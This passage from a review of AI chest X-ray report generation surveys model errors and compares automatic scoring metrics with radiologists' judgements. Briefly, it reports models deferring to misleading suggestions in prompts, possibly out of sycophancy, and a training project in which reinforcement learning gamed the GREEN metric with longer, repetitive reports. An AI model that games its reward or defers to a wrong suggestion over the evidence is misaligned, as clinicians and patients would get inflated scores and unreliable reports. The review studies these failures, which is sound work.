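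Omissions also remain a problem for a model trained on far more data. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) evaluates MAIRA-X, which Microsoft and Mayo Clinic trained on 2.4 million chest X-ray examinations. Nine radiologists checked its reports and the hospital's original reports against the images without knowing which were generated. They found at least one omission in 12.7% of the generated reports and 8.0% of the originals. Errors in the sentences the reports did contain were almost equally common in the two sets, at 12.3% and 11.0%. Clinically significant errors of any type appeared in 4.6% of the generated reports and 3.0% of the originals.

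### Sides, sizes and devices

Left-right errors have a separate cause, the convention of showing the patient's right side on the left of the image. *MedGround* (2026) used a vision-language model to check statements about medical images, and the model rejected correct statements because it confused the two sides. When the prompt included a reminder of the convention, the share of statements that passed rose from 88.95% to 97.22%.

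Specialist training doesn't guarantee that a model learns the left-right convention. In *CXR-Agent*, a student project at Imperial College London, Sharma (2024; not the Sharma behind MAIRA-X) tested the specialist model CheXagent on choices such as "left lung opacity" or "right lung opacity". It was right 45% to 55% of the time, depending on how much randomness the settings allowed, about as often as guessing would be.

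*Limitations in Chest X-Ray Interpretation by Vision-Capable Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, on 247 X-rays that two lung specialists had chosen because the abnormality, or its absence, was obvious. GPT-4o put the abnormality on the wrong side of the chest in 21 of its 44 partly correct answers, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in 30 of 71.

In *HalluCXR*, location errors made up only about 3% of the errors of the five models checked for them. Newer models may be better at locating findings, but the low figure has other possible explanations. A model can only put a finding on the wrong side if it reports the finding, and many of the answers were replies to yes-or-no questions. A Gemini model also judged all the answers, including Gemini 3 Flash's, using the hospital's report instead of the image.

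Severity errors were slightly more common in the same count, at about 5%. Radiologists usually judge size by eye, and there is no sharp line between "small" and "moderate", so a model learns these words from inconsistent examples. *CRIMSON* (2026), a method for scoring generated reports, treats "small" for "tiny" as negligible but "small" for "large" as significant, because that difference affects how urgently the patient needs care.

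Small findings are harder to detect. The 247 X-rays included 15 with a minimal effusion, like the one in the invented case. Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 Pro each described one of these fully correctly, and the two OpenAI models described none fully correctly. GPT-4o gave a fully correct description of one of the 22 X-rays with a single tumor, and the other models gave none. Shrinking the image may be one reason. In the Seoul study, however, AIRead and MedGemma found more nodules than the radiologists did, so models can detect small findings. But they also raised false alarms in 12.6% and 17.2% of the patients without nodules, compared with 3.0% for the radiologists.

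For tubes and lines, position matters as much as presence. Patients in intensive care may have a breathing tube, a feeding tube and several catheters (thin tubes into the veins or heart) at once, and staff use the X-ray to check that each tip is in the right place. The error list that radiologists helped draw up for *ReXErr-v1*, a collection of reports with deliberate errors, includes invented devices, wrong device names and wrong device positions. Lim and colleagues give an example of an invented device. Lingshu's report described a breathing tube in a 66-year-old woman who had come in with a fever and whose X-ray every reader considered normal.

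Sharma and colleagues designed MAIRA-X to report nine types of device. It was better than its predecessor, MAIRA-2, at naming devices, counting them and describing changes, but it still recognized misplaced ones poorly. Only 7.7% of the devices in its data were misplaced, so reporting that a device is correctly placed is nearly always the safer guess, as is reporting no pneumothorax. In the radiologists' review, device errors made up 32.2% of the insignificant errors and 43.4% of the significant ones. Sharma and colleagues advise radiologists to check the position of every device on the image themselves.

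### Comparisons with an X-ray the model never received

An invented comparison with an earlier examination is the easiest error to trace to its source. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched the MIMIC-CXR reports for 18 words that usually refer to an earlier examination, such as "unchanged", "stable" and "again". They found at least one of these words in 76.3% of the reports. This somewhat overstates how many reports refer to an earlier examination, since "change" can also describe the state of a bone. A model trained on these reports with single images learns to use such words without having an earlier image for comparison.

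To clean the reports, Ramesh and colleagues tried having GPT-3 rewrite the sentences that referred to earlier examinations. They also tried having a small language model mark individual words for deletion, which was cheaper and which they found more accurate. Deletion can damage a sentence, as when "with increased vascular cephalization, stable" became "vascular cephalization". It also doesn't work for "heart size is stable", because removing "stable" leaves no information about the heart. For the test reports, a radiologist and two medical students therefore replaced such phrases with a description of the heart's actual state.

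Retraining a system that assembles reports from existing sentences slightly raised its scores for similarity to the radiologists' reports, in the best setting from 0.229 to 0.235 on a scale whose maximum is 1. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) measured the error directly and found that 43.0% of generated reports referred to an earlier examination. Removing every training sentence with such a reference cut these errors by 99.8%, but also lowered the score for identifying diseases by 4.0%, probably because the deleted sentences had also described diseases.

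Some later developers did not clean the data. In Sharma's 2024 evaluation, CheXagent invented comparisons in 11 of 25 reports on abnormal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and in 15 of 19 on abnormal X-rays from Stanford. It invented none in its reports on normal X-rays, which were nearly identical to one another. The samples are small, but the difference suggests the model had learned to associate disease with the wording of follow-up reports.

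Lim and colleagues counted reports that contained anything a single frontal X-ray can't show, including comparisons, measurements, side views and the patient's history. They found such content in 0.3% of reports from AIRead, 5.4% from MedGemma, 11.0% from Lingshu, 12.3% from MedVersa and 17.4% from MAIRA-2. MAIRA-2 can use earlier images and reports but received none in this test. It may have had the highest rate because it had learned to write about patients with a known history.

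Cleaning the data to stop a model from inventing comparisons also stops it from making real ones, such as telling a doctor that an effusion is new. Models that receive the earlier image can make real comparisons. Libra, a baseline in *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), combines features from the current and earlier X-rays. MAIRA-X receives the earlier image and its report. On a test of whether each device was new, moved, removed, unchanged or unclear, its F1 score was 86.0, compared with 76.7 for MAIRA-2. The earlier report could also mislead a model, because the image-swap tests with MedGemma showed that a model can follow the accompanying text even after the image has changed.

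### Unwarranted certainty

The ReXVal scheme has no category for a finding that a report states too firmly. Suppose the lower right corner of the lung looks slightly blunt on the X-ray. "Small right pleural effusion" and "blunting that could reflect a small right effusion" name the same condition, but a doctor who reads the second would know to consider another examination. The radiologists in *RadMatch* recorded such overstatement as a separate type of error, which made up 14% of the 1,582 errors they marked. Researchers had planted the errors, so this share shows that radiologists notice and count overstatements, but not how often models make them.

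Generated reports can state uncertain findings as definite, partly because of how the model chooses its wording. In the Bayes example, a 68% chance of an effusion and a 99% chance would both produce the sentence "Pleural effusion", because that is the most probable wording in each case. The reader doesn't see the underlying probabilities. Generated reports do contain hedges such as "could reflect", but a model may have learned them as the usual way to write about pneumonia, so they don't necessarily mark the cases in which it is unsure.

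In Sharma's project, two respiratory registrars (doctors in specialist training) rated CheXagent's reports in sessions totaling more than six hours. When a report confidently stated a finding they couldn't see, they went back to check the X-ray. Sharma observed that this slowed them down and reduced their trust in the system. However, nobody timed them, and they soon recognized CheXagent's style although the reports were anonymous. The observation still makes sense, since readers take longer to dismiss a false "there is a mass" than a false "possible mass".

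Sharma then built a system in which a classifier estimates the probability of each disease and a language model writes the report to match. Its reports contained no invented comparisons, and its best version produced fewer dangerous reports on abnormal X-rays than CheXagent. However, the registrars rated only 20% of that version's reports on these X-rays as similar to or better than the hospital's, compared with 24% of CheXagent's. The classifier and the language model both made errors that better wording did not offset.

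Hedging every finding would be no better. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026), which describes software for finding mistakes in reports, counts it as an error when a report mentions a clear finding only in uncertain terms. Asking the model for a numerical confidence score doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Wang and Li ended every prompt with a request for a confidence from 0 to 100%. Qwen2-VL, an older open model, gave 100% in 89% of its answers, and 73.6% of those answers contained errors. Gemini 3 Flash's confidence matched its accuracy much better, but GPT-5.1's did not, so the same score can't be interpreted the same way for different models.

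### When the question contains the answer

A doctor who requests a report may mention a suspicion. Dietrich and colleagues at the University of Toronto tested what happens when the suspicion is wrong. *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes their study. Ten models answered 400 multiple-choice exam questions with four options each, half of them with images. The researchers then added one of three kinds of misleading text: a confident, expert-like statement, a suggestion that the more sophisticated answer was preferable, or a striking but misleading fact.

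| Prompt | Text-only questions | Questions with images |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading text | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Confident expert statement | 63.7% | 14.6% |
| Preference for the sophisticated answer | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| Striking but misleading fact | 80.4% | 19.9% |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy, so on questions with images the models did worse than chance under all three prompts and must often have followed the misleading text. Telling the models to look for misleading cues and ignore them raised accuracy on these questions by 15.8 points, and showing them one example of misleading text raised it by 24.9 points, but neither restored the original accuracy.

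Some of this may be sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with the person asking. The model may also simply use whatever text it receives. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, July 2026) separated these explanations using two small medical models, LLaVA-Med 7B and MedGemma 4B. Each model first answered questions about X-rays and other scans and explained its reasoning. GPT-4o-mini then changed one clinical detail in the explanation, such as "enlarged" to "normal", so that it supported a different answer. The researchers gave the altered text back to the model as "evidence", along with the same image, and recorded whether the answer changed.

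MedGemma changed 55.9% of its answers when instructed to trust the evidence and 46.9% without that instruction, so the instruction accounted for only about a sixth of the changes. In LLaVA-Med, the instruction made no clear difference (36.3% with it and 38.0% without). Naming a senior radiologist rather than a medical student as the text's author made little difference. MedGemma changed 46.1% of its answers for the radiologist and 42.5% for the student, and LLaVA-Med followed the two about equally. Calling the text the model's own earlier finding had no clear effect on MedGemma, but it cut LLaVA-Med's rate from 38.0% with the neutral "evidence" label to 18.4%. Even the neutral label suggests that the text is reliable, so the study can't rule out that deference caused some of the changes. But both models often followed the text without being told to trust it or that an expert had written it,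 so a doctor's mistaken remark could also mislead them.

Changing the side named in the text had the least effect. MedGemma's answer followed the altered text 26.3% of the time and LLaVA-Med's 3.4%, though these figures come from only 38 and 29 questions. It seems more likely that such models handle the words "left" and "right" poorly than that these two relied on the image to tell the sides apart, since CheXagent did no better than chance on sides.

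None of these studies compared error rates with and without a radiologist role. Wang and Li's prompts had no role, and the Toronto and July 2026 studies attributed authority to the added text rather than to the model. A radiologist role has not been shown to reduce any type of error in chest X-ray reports. It might make false findings and unwarranted certainty more common, since in text-only tests, expert roles lengthened answers and raised models' estimates of their own accuracy. In *HalluCXR*, answers with errors were about three times as long as those without, although much of that gap reflects the short yes-or-no answers. A role alone can't prevent invented comparisons with earlier X-rays, since it doesn't give the model any earlier X-rays.

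### Patient groups and hospitals

Average error rates can hide differences between patients. The most dangerous difference is in underdiagnosis. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a study of chest X-ray models, defines underdiagnosis as the rate at which patients with disease are called healthy. A generated report with this error would describe only normal findings for a sick patient.

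There is little direct evidence on whether report generators perform differently across patient groups, but it is mostly reassuring. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* found no statistically significant difference in UniRG-CXR's scores by sex, age or race. However, the average score was 1.13 for White women and 0.92 for women who were not White, a gap of about a fifth, so the test may have had too few patients to confirm a real difference. Lim and colleagues found that the models ranked similarly for men and women and for older and younger patients. MAIRA-X did no worse on patients who were not White, but 91.5% of the patients in its data were White, and Sharma and colleagues themselves urge caution.

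A small gap between patient groups can mean that a model performs about equally poorly for all of them. *FairLLaVA* (2026), which presents a training method for reducing such gaps, reports that the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B had the smallest differences between racial groups and between age groups. But its overall score was 16.10, less than half of FairLLaVA's 34.32.

A model's accuracy can depend on which hospital the X-rays come from. All the reports that CheXagent learned from came from one hospital in Boston. The registrars rated its accuracy on abnormal X-rays at 2.44 for images from that hospital and 1.84 for images from Stanford, though only one of the two registrars rated the Stanford images. Training on data from several hospitals doesn't remove the need for local tests. The radiologists who checked MAIRA-X reviewed X-rays from a single Mayo Clinic site, and Sharma and colleagues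 say that each of the clinic's other sites will need its own evaluation before using the model.

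## Scoring a generated report automatically against a radiologist's report

A test set can contain thousands of X-rays, so paying radiologists to check every report from every new model would be too expensive. Developers instead use software that scores each generated report by comparing it with a radiologist's report. The software uses only the text of the two reports, not the image, so two accurate descriptions of the same chest can get very different scores if they are worded differently.

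In the invented case, the reference report reads "Small right pleural effusion. Mild cardiomegaly. No pneumothorax." Suppose that two models describe the X-ray as follows:

- Draft A: "Small left pleural effusion. Mild cardiomegaly. No pneumothorax."
- Draft B: "The heart is mildly enlarged. There is a little fluid in the right pleural space. No pneumothorax is seen."

Draft A puts the fluid on the wrong side, which is dangerous if a doctor decides to drain it. Draft B is correct, though few radiologists would word it that way.

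### Word overlap

The oldest scores come from research on machine translation and summarization. BLEU counts how many of the draft's n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words, also occur in the reference report:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\left(\text{count}_{\text{draft}}(g),\ \text{count}_{\text{ref}}(g)\right)}{\sum_{g} \text{count}_{\text{draft}}(g)}$$

Here $g$ runs over the distinct n-grams in the draft, and the minimum prevents a draft from gaining credit by repeating a phrase. If we ignore capitals and punctuation, Draft A has seven two-word sequences, five of which are in the reference report, so $p_2 = 5/7 = 0.71$. Draft B has 18, and only "right pleural" and "no pneumothorax" match, so $p_2 = 2/18 = 0.11$.

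The full score combines the precisions up to a chosen length and penalizes drafts that are shorter than the reference report. For sequences of up to two words,

$$\text{BLEU-2} = \min\left(1,\ e^{1 - r/c}\right)\sqrt{p_1\,p_2}$$

where $r$ and $c$ are the lengths of the reference report and the draft in words. Draft A gets 0.79 and Draft B gets 0.15.

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come between them. The score balances the fraction of the draft and the fraction of the reference report that this series covers. Draft A shares seven of its eight words with the reference report and scores 0.88. Draft B shares only four words and scores 0.30.

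These two scores were still standard in 2024, when *A Survey of Deep Learning-based Radiology Report Generation Using Multimodal Data* counted 90 works that used BLEU and 81 that used ROUGE-L. BERTScore, a later text-similarity score, compares vectors that represent each word in its context, so "fluid" can partly match "effusion".

In *RaTEScore*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested how well such scores reflect meaning. They had a language model rewrite 847 hospital reports twice, once with synonyms and once to express the opposite. A useful score should be higher for the synonymous version, but BLEU was higher for it in only 11.9% of cases, ROUGE-L in 11.7% and BERTScore in 14.0%. Reversing a sentence's meaning often takes a single word, such as "no", while a synonymous version can change most of the words.

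### Disease labels

CheXbert-F1 ignores wording and compares diagnoses. CheXbert is a program that reads a report and gives each of 14 standard labels, such as "pleural effusion", one of four values: present, absent, uncertain or blank. Under the usual convention, which *STRIVE* (2026) describes, "present" is positive and the other three values are negative. With $TP$ for labels that are positive in both reports, $FP$ for those positive only in the draft and $FN$ for those positive only in the reference report,

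$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The reference report in the invented case has two positive labels, pleural effusion and cardiomegaly. Draft A has the same two, so its F1 is 1. Draft B also has an F1 of 1, assuming CheXbert labels "fluid in the right pleural space" as an effusion and a "mildly enlarged" heart as cardiomegaly.

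The labels don't record side or size, so "Massive left pleural effusion. Severe cardiomegaly." would also score 1. Leaving out the sentence on pneumothorax wouldn't change the score, because "absent" and "blank" both count as negative. A draft that hedged with "could reflect a small effusion" would score lower, because an uncertain label counts as a missed one. Researchers usually add up the counts over a whole test set. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* notes that some use all 14 labels and others only five, so CheXbert scores from different papers may not be comparable.

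### Findings and how they relate

RadGraph-F1 keeps more of the report's content. As *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* explains, a program turns each report into a graph. Each node is a clinical term with a type, such as an observation that is present or absent, and each edge is a relation between two terms, such as "located at". The score averages two F1 scores, one for matching nodes and one for matching edges.

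Split by hand, the invented reference report has seven terms (small, right, pleural, effusion, mild, cardiomegaly, and pneumothorax, marked as absent) and four relations, such as "small" modifying "effusion". Draft A matches six of the terms and three of the relations, so its average score across the two is about 0.80. Only three of Draft B's nine terms match, and none of its relations do, so it scores about 0.19. The program might split the sentences differently, but exact matching of terms would still favor Draft A.

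The program also makes mistakes. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* puts its F1 on reference reports at about 0.73 to 0.82, so even a faithful report in different words should not be expected to score near 1. Published report generators typically score between 0.15 and 0.49.

Zhao and colleagues designed RaTEScore to handle synonyms. One model sorts the terms in a report into five types: anatomy, abnormality, disease, and the negated forms of the last two. A second model turns each term into a vector, so that terms with similar meanings, such as "lung" and "pulmonary", have similar vectors. The metric pairs each term with the most similar one in the other report, lowers the similarity if the types differ, and gives more weight to abnormalities than to normal findings.

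On the 847 rewritten reports, RaTEScore was higher for the synonyms in 67.0% of cases, compared with 46.3% for RadGraph-F1 and 66.6% for CheXbert. The researchers who developed RaTEScore also designed this test, and the metric still failed in a third of cases. RaTEScore also has no separate entity type for left and right.

### A composite fitted to radiologists' error counts

Yu and colleagues, who made the ReXVal dataset of radiologists' error counts, also used such counts to build a composite score, RadCliQ. It is a linear model,

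$$\text{RadCliQ} = w_0 + w_1\,\text{BLEU} + w_2\,\text{BERTScore} + w_3\,\text{SembScore} + w_4\,\text{RadGraph-F1}$$

in which SembScore is the similarity between the CheXbert label vectors of the two reports. Yu and colleagues chose the weights so that the result follows the number of errors that radiologists counted, so a lower RadCliQ is better.

Weighting makes the combination more useful than most of its parts, but it can't add information that all the parts lack. For example, none of the four parts has a separate penalty for placing a finding on the wrong side of the chest.

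### Language models as judges

The newest metrics give both reports to a language model and ask it to list the differences. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, had GPT-4 annotate 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports using the six error types from ReXVal, then trained a model with 7 billion parameters to do the same. A hospital can run this smaller model itself, so its reports don't have to leave the building. The score is

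$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{clinically significant errors}}$$

and it is 0 if no finding matches.

GREEN counts normal statements as findings, so the invented reference report has three findings. If the judge records the wrong side as one significant error and doesn't count the effusion as matched, Draft A scores 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67. If it records two errors, a false left effusion and a missed right one, Draft A scores 2/(2 + 2) = 0.50. Draft B matches all three findings without an error and scores 1 either way.

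GREEN treats all significant errors as equally serious. *CRIMSON* instead gives each abnormal finding a weight $w$: 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it affects treatment but isn't urgent, 0.25 if it matters little, and 0 if it is harmless or expected at the patient's age. Calcium in the aorta is expected at 75 but may need attention at 25. Normal findings don't count. A correctly reported finding earns its full weight, and one with a significant mistake in its description earns $w \cdot w/(w + 0.5)$. The score is the total credit minus the weights of any false findings, all divided by the total weight of the findings in the reference report.

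Suppose the effusion has a weight of 0.5 and the mildly enlarged heart 0.25. Draft A earns 0.25 for the effusion on the wrong side and 0.25 for the heart, out of a possible 0.75, and scores 0.67. Draft B scores 1. Scores can also be negative, in which case the formula changes to keep them above −1. When the reference report contains abnormal findings, a report with only normal findings would score 0. A lower score means correcting the draft would probably take more work than starting from a normal template.

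| Metric | Draft A (wrong side) | Draft B (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-word overlap | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| CheXbert-F1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RadGraph-F1 (split by hand) | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| GREEN-style count | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| CRIMSON formula (assumed weights) | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Published tests show the same division. The CRIMSON team wrote 30 small ranking problems, and three chest radiologists agreed on the right order for each. GREEN and CRIMSON solved all three problems about location errors, and the other seven metrics solved none. CRIMSON solved all 30 problems and GREEN solved 10, but CRIMSON's perfect score is less impressive because the same team designed the metric and the problems. GREEN's small model is also least reliable on location errors, where its counts differed more from the six radiologists' average than any individual radiologist's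 did.

### How well the scores agree with radiologists

Researchers usually test a metric with Kendall's tau. They take every pair of drafts and check whether the one with fewer errors, according to radiologists, also has the better score:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A common variant of Kendall's tau adjusts for ties. Without ties, a tau of 0.6 means the metric puts 80% of pairs in the same order as the radiologists, and a tau of 0 means it does no better than chance.

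*RadMatch* presents a newer judge, which uses a language model to list the findings in each report, match them and grade every difference. The paper also compares the metrics on three sets of annotated reports. In the table, the ReXVal column uses all errors, and the other two use only the significant ones.

| Metric | ReXVal (200 drafts) | RadEvalExpert (624 drafts) | RadPref (200 drafts) |
|---|---|---|---|
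| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.30 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Radiologists with each other | 0.81 | not available | 0.77 |

Most metrics look respectable on ReXVal, but *RadRef* (2026) explains that its drafts are other patients' reports, and that software chose each one because it scored highly on one of four metrics. The RadEvalExpert drafts come from three report generators, which is closer to what developers want to measure. On those drafts, the word-overlap scores and RadGraph-F1 do no better than chance.

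CheXbert-F1 did worse than chance on these drafts. Xu and colleagues, who released RadEvalExpert with their *RadEval* toolkit, found that reports with higher CheXbert-F1 scores tended to have slightly greater numbers of significant errors (a tau of 0.07 in the wrong direction). On ReXVal, where metrics agree better with radiologists, Zhao and colleagues report a tau of 0.53 for RaTEScore, barely above the 0.52 they quote for RadGraph-F1. They also had radiologists rate reports from nine types of imaging, and RaTEScore's lead on whole reports was similarly small (0.46 to 0.44).

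Part of the agreement in the table comes from differences between patients. A patient with many abnormalities gives every model more chances to make mistakes, so a metric can do well by separating difficult cases from easy ones. When the RadMatch paper compared only drafts for the same patient, its metric's lead over CRIMSON on RadEvalExpert shrank from 0.27 to 0.10. In a similar comparison by Xu and colleagues, GREEN reached 0.20, BERTScore 0.16 and BLEU 0.15. All these metrics are weak guides for choosing the best of several reports on one X-ray, and GREEN's advantage over BLEU is small.

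The RadMatch paper also tests a much simpler method, which asks the same language model once to count the significant errors. It did about as well (0.81 on ReXVal and 0.56 on RadEvalExpert). Six general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, gave nearly the same agreement when used as the judge, but the small MedGemma 1.5 4B reached only 0.38 on RadEvalExpert. The judge's capability therefore seems to matter more than the procedure. The advantage of the longer procedure is that a person can check each counted error. Three radiologists did so for 60 examinations and confirmed 93.6% of the errors, but of the 100 errors that RadMatch had called significant, they considered only 75 significant.

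Scores with the same name can also differ between papers. For RadCliQ on ReXVal, Ostmeier and colleagues report a tau of 0.61, while *CRIMSON* reports values from 0.12 to 0.35. *CRIMSON* counted only significant errors, analyzed 50 drafts at a time and used the software from *RadEval*, and any of these choices could have contributed to the difference. Xu and colleagues wrote that software partly because composite scores such as RadCliQ are hard to reproduce.

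The choice of metric can decide which model looks better. Mall and colleagues scored two versions of Harrison.Rad 1.5 on reports from ReXGradient-160K. The standard version scored higher on ROUGE-L (0.204 versus 0.179), but the enhanced version scored higher on RadGraph-F1 (0.142 versus 0.124) and on the developers' preferred automatic judge (73.0% versus 68.9%).

### Changing only the style of the reference report

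Two radiologists can find the same things on an X-ray and write very different reports. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects the scores. With a radiologist's guidance, they first drew up a taxonomy of eight ways reports can differ without a real change in meaning.

| Group | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | Structure | Headings and numbered lists, or continuous prose |
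| Organization | Section assignment | Comparisons in the findings, the impression or both |
| Completeness | Findings scope | All normal findings, or mainly the key abnormalities |
| Granularity | Anatomical detail | "Right upper lobe anterior segment" or "right lung" |
| Granularity | Measurements | "Cardiothoracic ratio of 0.55" or "mild cardiomegaly" |
| Language | Terminology | "Cardiomegaly" or "enlarged cardiac silhouette" |
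| Language | Hedging | "Worrisome for" or "concerning for" |
| Language | Negation | "No pneumothorax, no pleural effusion" or "pleura appear normal" |

REREF uses OpenAI's o3 to rewrite a reference report, changing one of eight features of its style. A second request to o3 checks that the style changed as intended and that the clinical meaning stayed the same. If the check fails, the model tries again, up to five times. REREF skips changes that would require new information, such as measurements the radiologist never gave. Four of the features can change in two directions and the others in one, so each report can have up to 12 new versions.

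Thirteen radiologists checked 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports, 10 for each combination of style and dataset. At least two radiologists rated each pair, and a third and if necessary a fourth settled disagreements. They considered the rewritten report at least as realistic as the original in 92.7% of pairs. They rated 89.4% of pairs as clinically equivalent and another 9.4% as differing in ways unlikely to affect treatment. In the remaining six pairs, the difference could have led a doctor to a different decision. These ratings support the method, although a few of the score changes below may reflect small changes in meaning.

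Jeong and colleagues then had nine open models write findings for 13,533 examinations from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert Plus, IU X-ray and ReXGradient-160K. They scored each generated report against both the original and the rewritten reference report, so any difference between the two scores had to come from the reference report.

To compare metrics with different scales, they divided each change by the metric's ordinary spread across models and datasets. They then measured how much these changes varied, using the interquartile range averaged over the 12 styles. CRIMSON varied least, at 0.08, followed by GREEN at 0.25, RaTEScore at 0.38, RadCliQ at 0.51 and RadGraph-F1 at 0.74. Some styles changed RadCliQ or RadGraph-F1 by 1.5 to 2 times their ordinary spread. CRIMSON was probably the most stable because it leaves out normal findings, which radiologists report in the most varied ways.

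In one example from IU X-ray, rewriting the reference report lowered the GREEN score from 0.833 to 0 for the same X-ray and generated report. The specialist model CheXagent had missed an old, harmless nodule but correctly described the normal findings. The original score is what five matched findings and one error would produce. The rewritten reference kept the same diagnosis but summarized the normal findings in fewer words, and GREEN no longer matched any of them to CheXagent's more detailed statements.

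Such changes matter because they affect models unequally. One rewriting replaced separate mentions of the heart and the mediastinum (the space between the lungs) with the word "cardiomediastinal". This improved the RadCliQ result of the specialist model MedVersa by 0.07 and worsened MedGemma 4B's by 0.13. MedVersa already used the word in 59.6% of its reports on ReXGradient-160K, compared with 0.7% for MedGemma.

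The ranking of the models also changed with the style of the reference reports. On MIMIC-CXR, with the original reference reports, Libra ranked first on RadCliQ, and CheXOne, a newer model that reasons before it answers, ranked third. When the reference reports described the normal findings only briefly, CheXOne ranked first and Libra second. Across all 12 styles, Libra was significantly better than CheXOne in two, significantly worse in six and tied with it in four.

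Jeong and colleagues made 144 such comparisons, one for each pair of models on each dataset. For the typical style, the order of the two models reversed and the statistical conclusion changed in 7.6% of comparisons with RadGraph-F1, 7.0% with RadCliQ and 4.7% with RaTEScore. Such changes were rare with CRIMSON and CheXbert-F1, though CheXbert-F1 is stable because it measures so little. Combining several style changes generally altered the rankings more.

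Two choices affect these numbers. The team ran CRIMSON and GREEN with small open models as judges, and a stronger judge might be more stable. They also scored only the findings section, so any content that a rewriting moved into the impression was left out of the comparison. Neither choice affects the result for Libra and CheXOne when the normal findings were shortened, because RadCliQ uses no such judge and no content had to move between sections.

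### The ReXrank leaderboard

*ReXrank*, the main public ranking of report generators, orders models by default by RadCliQ, one of the more sensitive metrics. It uses the inverse, 1/RadCliQ, so that higher is better. It also reports BLEU-2, BERTScore, SembScore, RadGraph-F1, RaTEScore, GREEN and FineRadScore, in which a language model counts the lines that need correction and grades how serious each one is.

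Taking the reciprocal of RadCliQ exaggerates differences among the best-scoring reports. An improvement in RadCliQ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the ranking score from 2 to 2.5, but an equal improvement from 0.2 to 0.1 raises it from 5 to 10. Jeong and colleagues negated RadCliQ instead, because the reciprocal becomes unstable when RadCliQ is close to zero.

MedVersa led the ReXrank leaderboard when it opened in November 2024. By September 9, 2026, the leaderboard listed 29 models for writing the findings section and nine for writing both findings and impression. Developers also use ReXrank's method for their own tests. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* used it to test UniRG-CXR in January 2026.

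The best model now depends on the metric. Among the nine open models that Jeong and colleagues tested on MIMIC-CXR, Libra had the best RadCliQ score. The RadMatch team tested a partly different group of ten models on ReXrank's selection of MIMIC-CXR cases, and CheXagent-2 made the fewest significant errors, 2.08 per report. First place on ReXrank shows that a model's reports resemble the reference reports on the chosen metric, which is weaker evidence of accuracy than the ranking suggests.

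The RadMatch evaluation also included a fixed report that describes every patient as normal. This report averaged 2.53 significant errors on MIMIC-CXR, and only three of the ten models did significantly better. Across the three public datasets in ReXrank, models beat the fixed report in six of 30 tests. On IU X-ray, where most patients are healthy, the fixed report averaged 0.38 errors and the best model averaged 0.37. A model's score should therefore be published beside the fixed report's score, because a model may get a respectable score without using the image.

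### How a radiologist role can raise a score

Suppose a model writes Draft B when asked plainly to describe the X-ray. When the prompt starts with "You are an experienced radiologist", the model detects the same things but writes "Small right pleural effusion. Mild cardiomegaly. No pneumothorax." The report's two-word overlap rises from 0.11 to 1.00, and its RadGraph-F1 from about 0.19 to 1.00. A researcher who looked only at these scores would conclude that the role had made the model much better at reading X-rays.

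GREEN is less sensitive to wording, but a role prompt can also raise the score by leading the model to add routine normal statements. Suppose the reference report also mentions three normal structures, and the judge doesn't count leaving them out as a significant error. Draft A would score 0.67 without them and 5/(5 + 1) = 0.83 with them, even though the effusion would still be on the wrong side.

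Reinforcement learning can exploit this weakness much further. The RadMatch paper describes an earlier project, CheXalign, that used GREEN as the training signal. GREEN favored reports that were up to 2.5 times longer, mostly because of repetition.

A role could also lower a score without making the X-ray reading less accurate. In the text-only tests, expert roles made answers longer, and extra sentences reduce BLEU's precision when the reference report is short. "Experienced radiologist" does not specify a hospital or a house style, so the same prompt might raise scores on one dataset and lower them on another.

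A fair test of the role prompt therefore needs a control prompt that asks for the same style without assigning a role, for example by including two sample reports from the hospital. If the control prompt raises the score as much as the role prompt does, the gain came from style. Researchers should also score every report against several equivalent reference reports, as Jeong and colleagues recommend for comparing models, and use a metric that counts errors in abnormal findings. An improvement that appears only with some styles of reference report is weak evidence that the model reads the image better.

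## How radiologists judge generated reports

Radiologists can check a generated report against the X-ray, which the scoring software never receives. In blinded studies, they have rated reports from the best specialist models about as highly, on average, as the reports that hospitals issued. These averages are weaker evidence than they seem, because they depend on how many of the patients were healthy and because the hospitals' reports also contain many errors.

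### Preferring a report, marking its errors or grading it

In a typical study, raters receive an X-ray and two or more reports on it, in random order and without the authors' names. This blinding keeps opinions about AI out of the scores, but it is rarely complete. In the Seoul study by Lim and colleagues, MedGemma's reports were so much longer than the hospital's that the three thoracic radiologists rating them could probably tell the two apart after a few cases.

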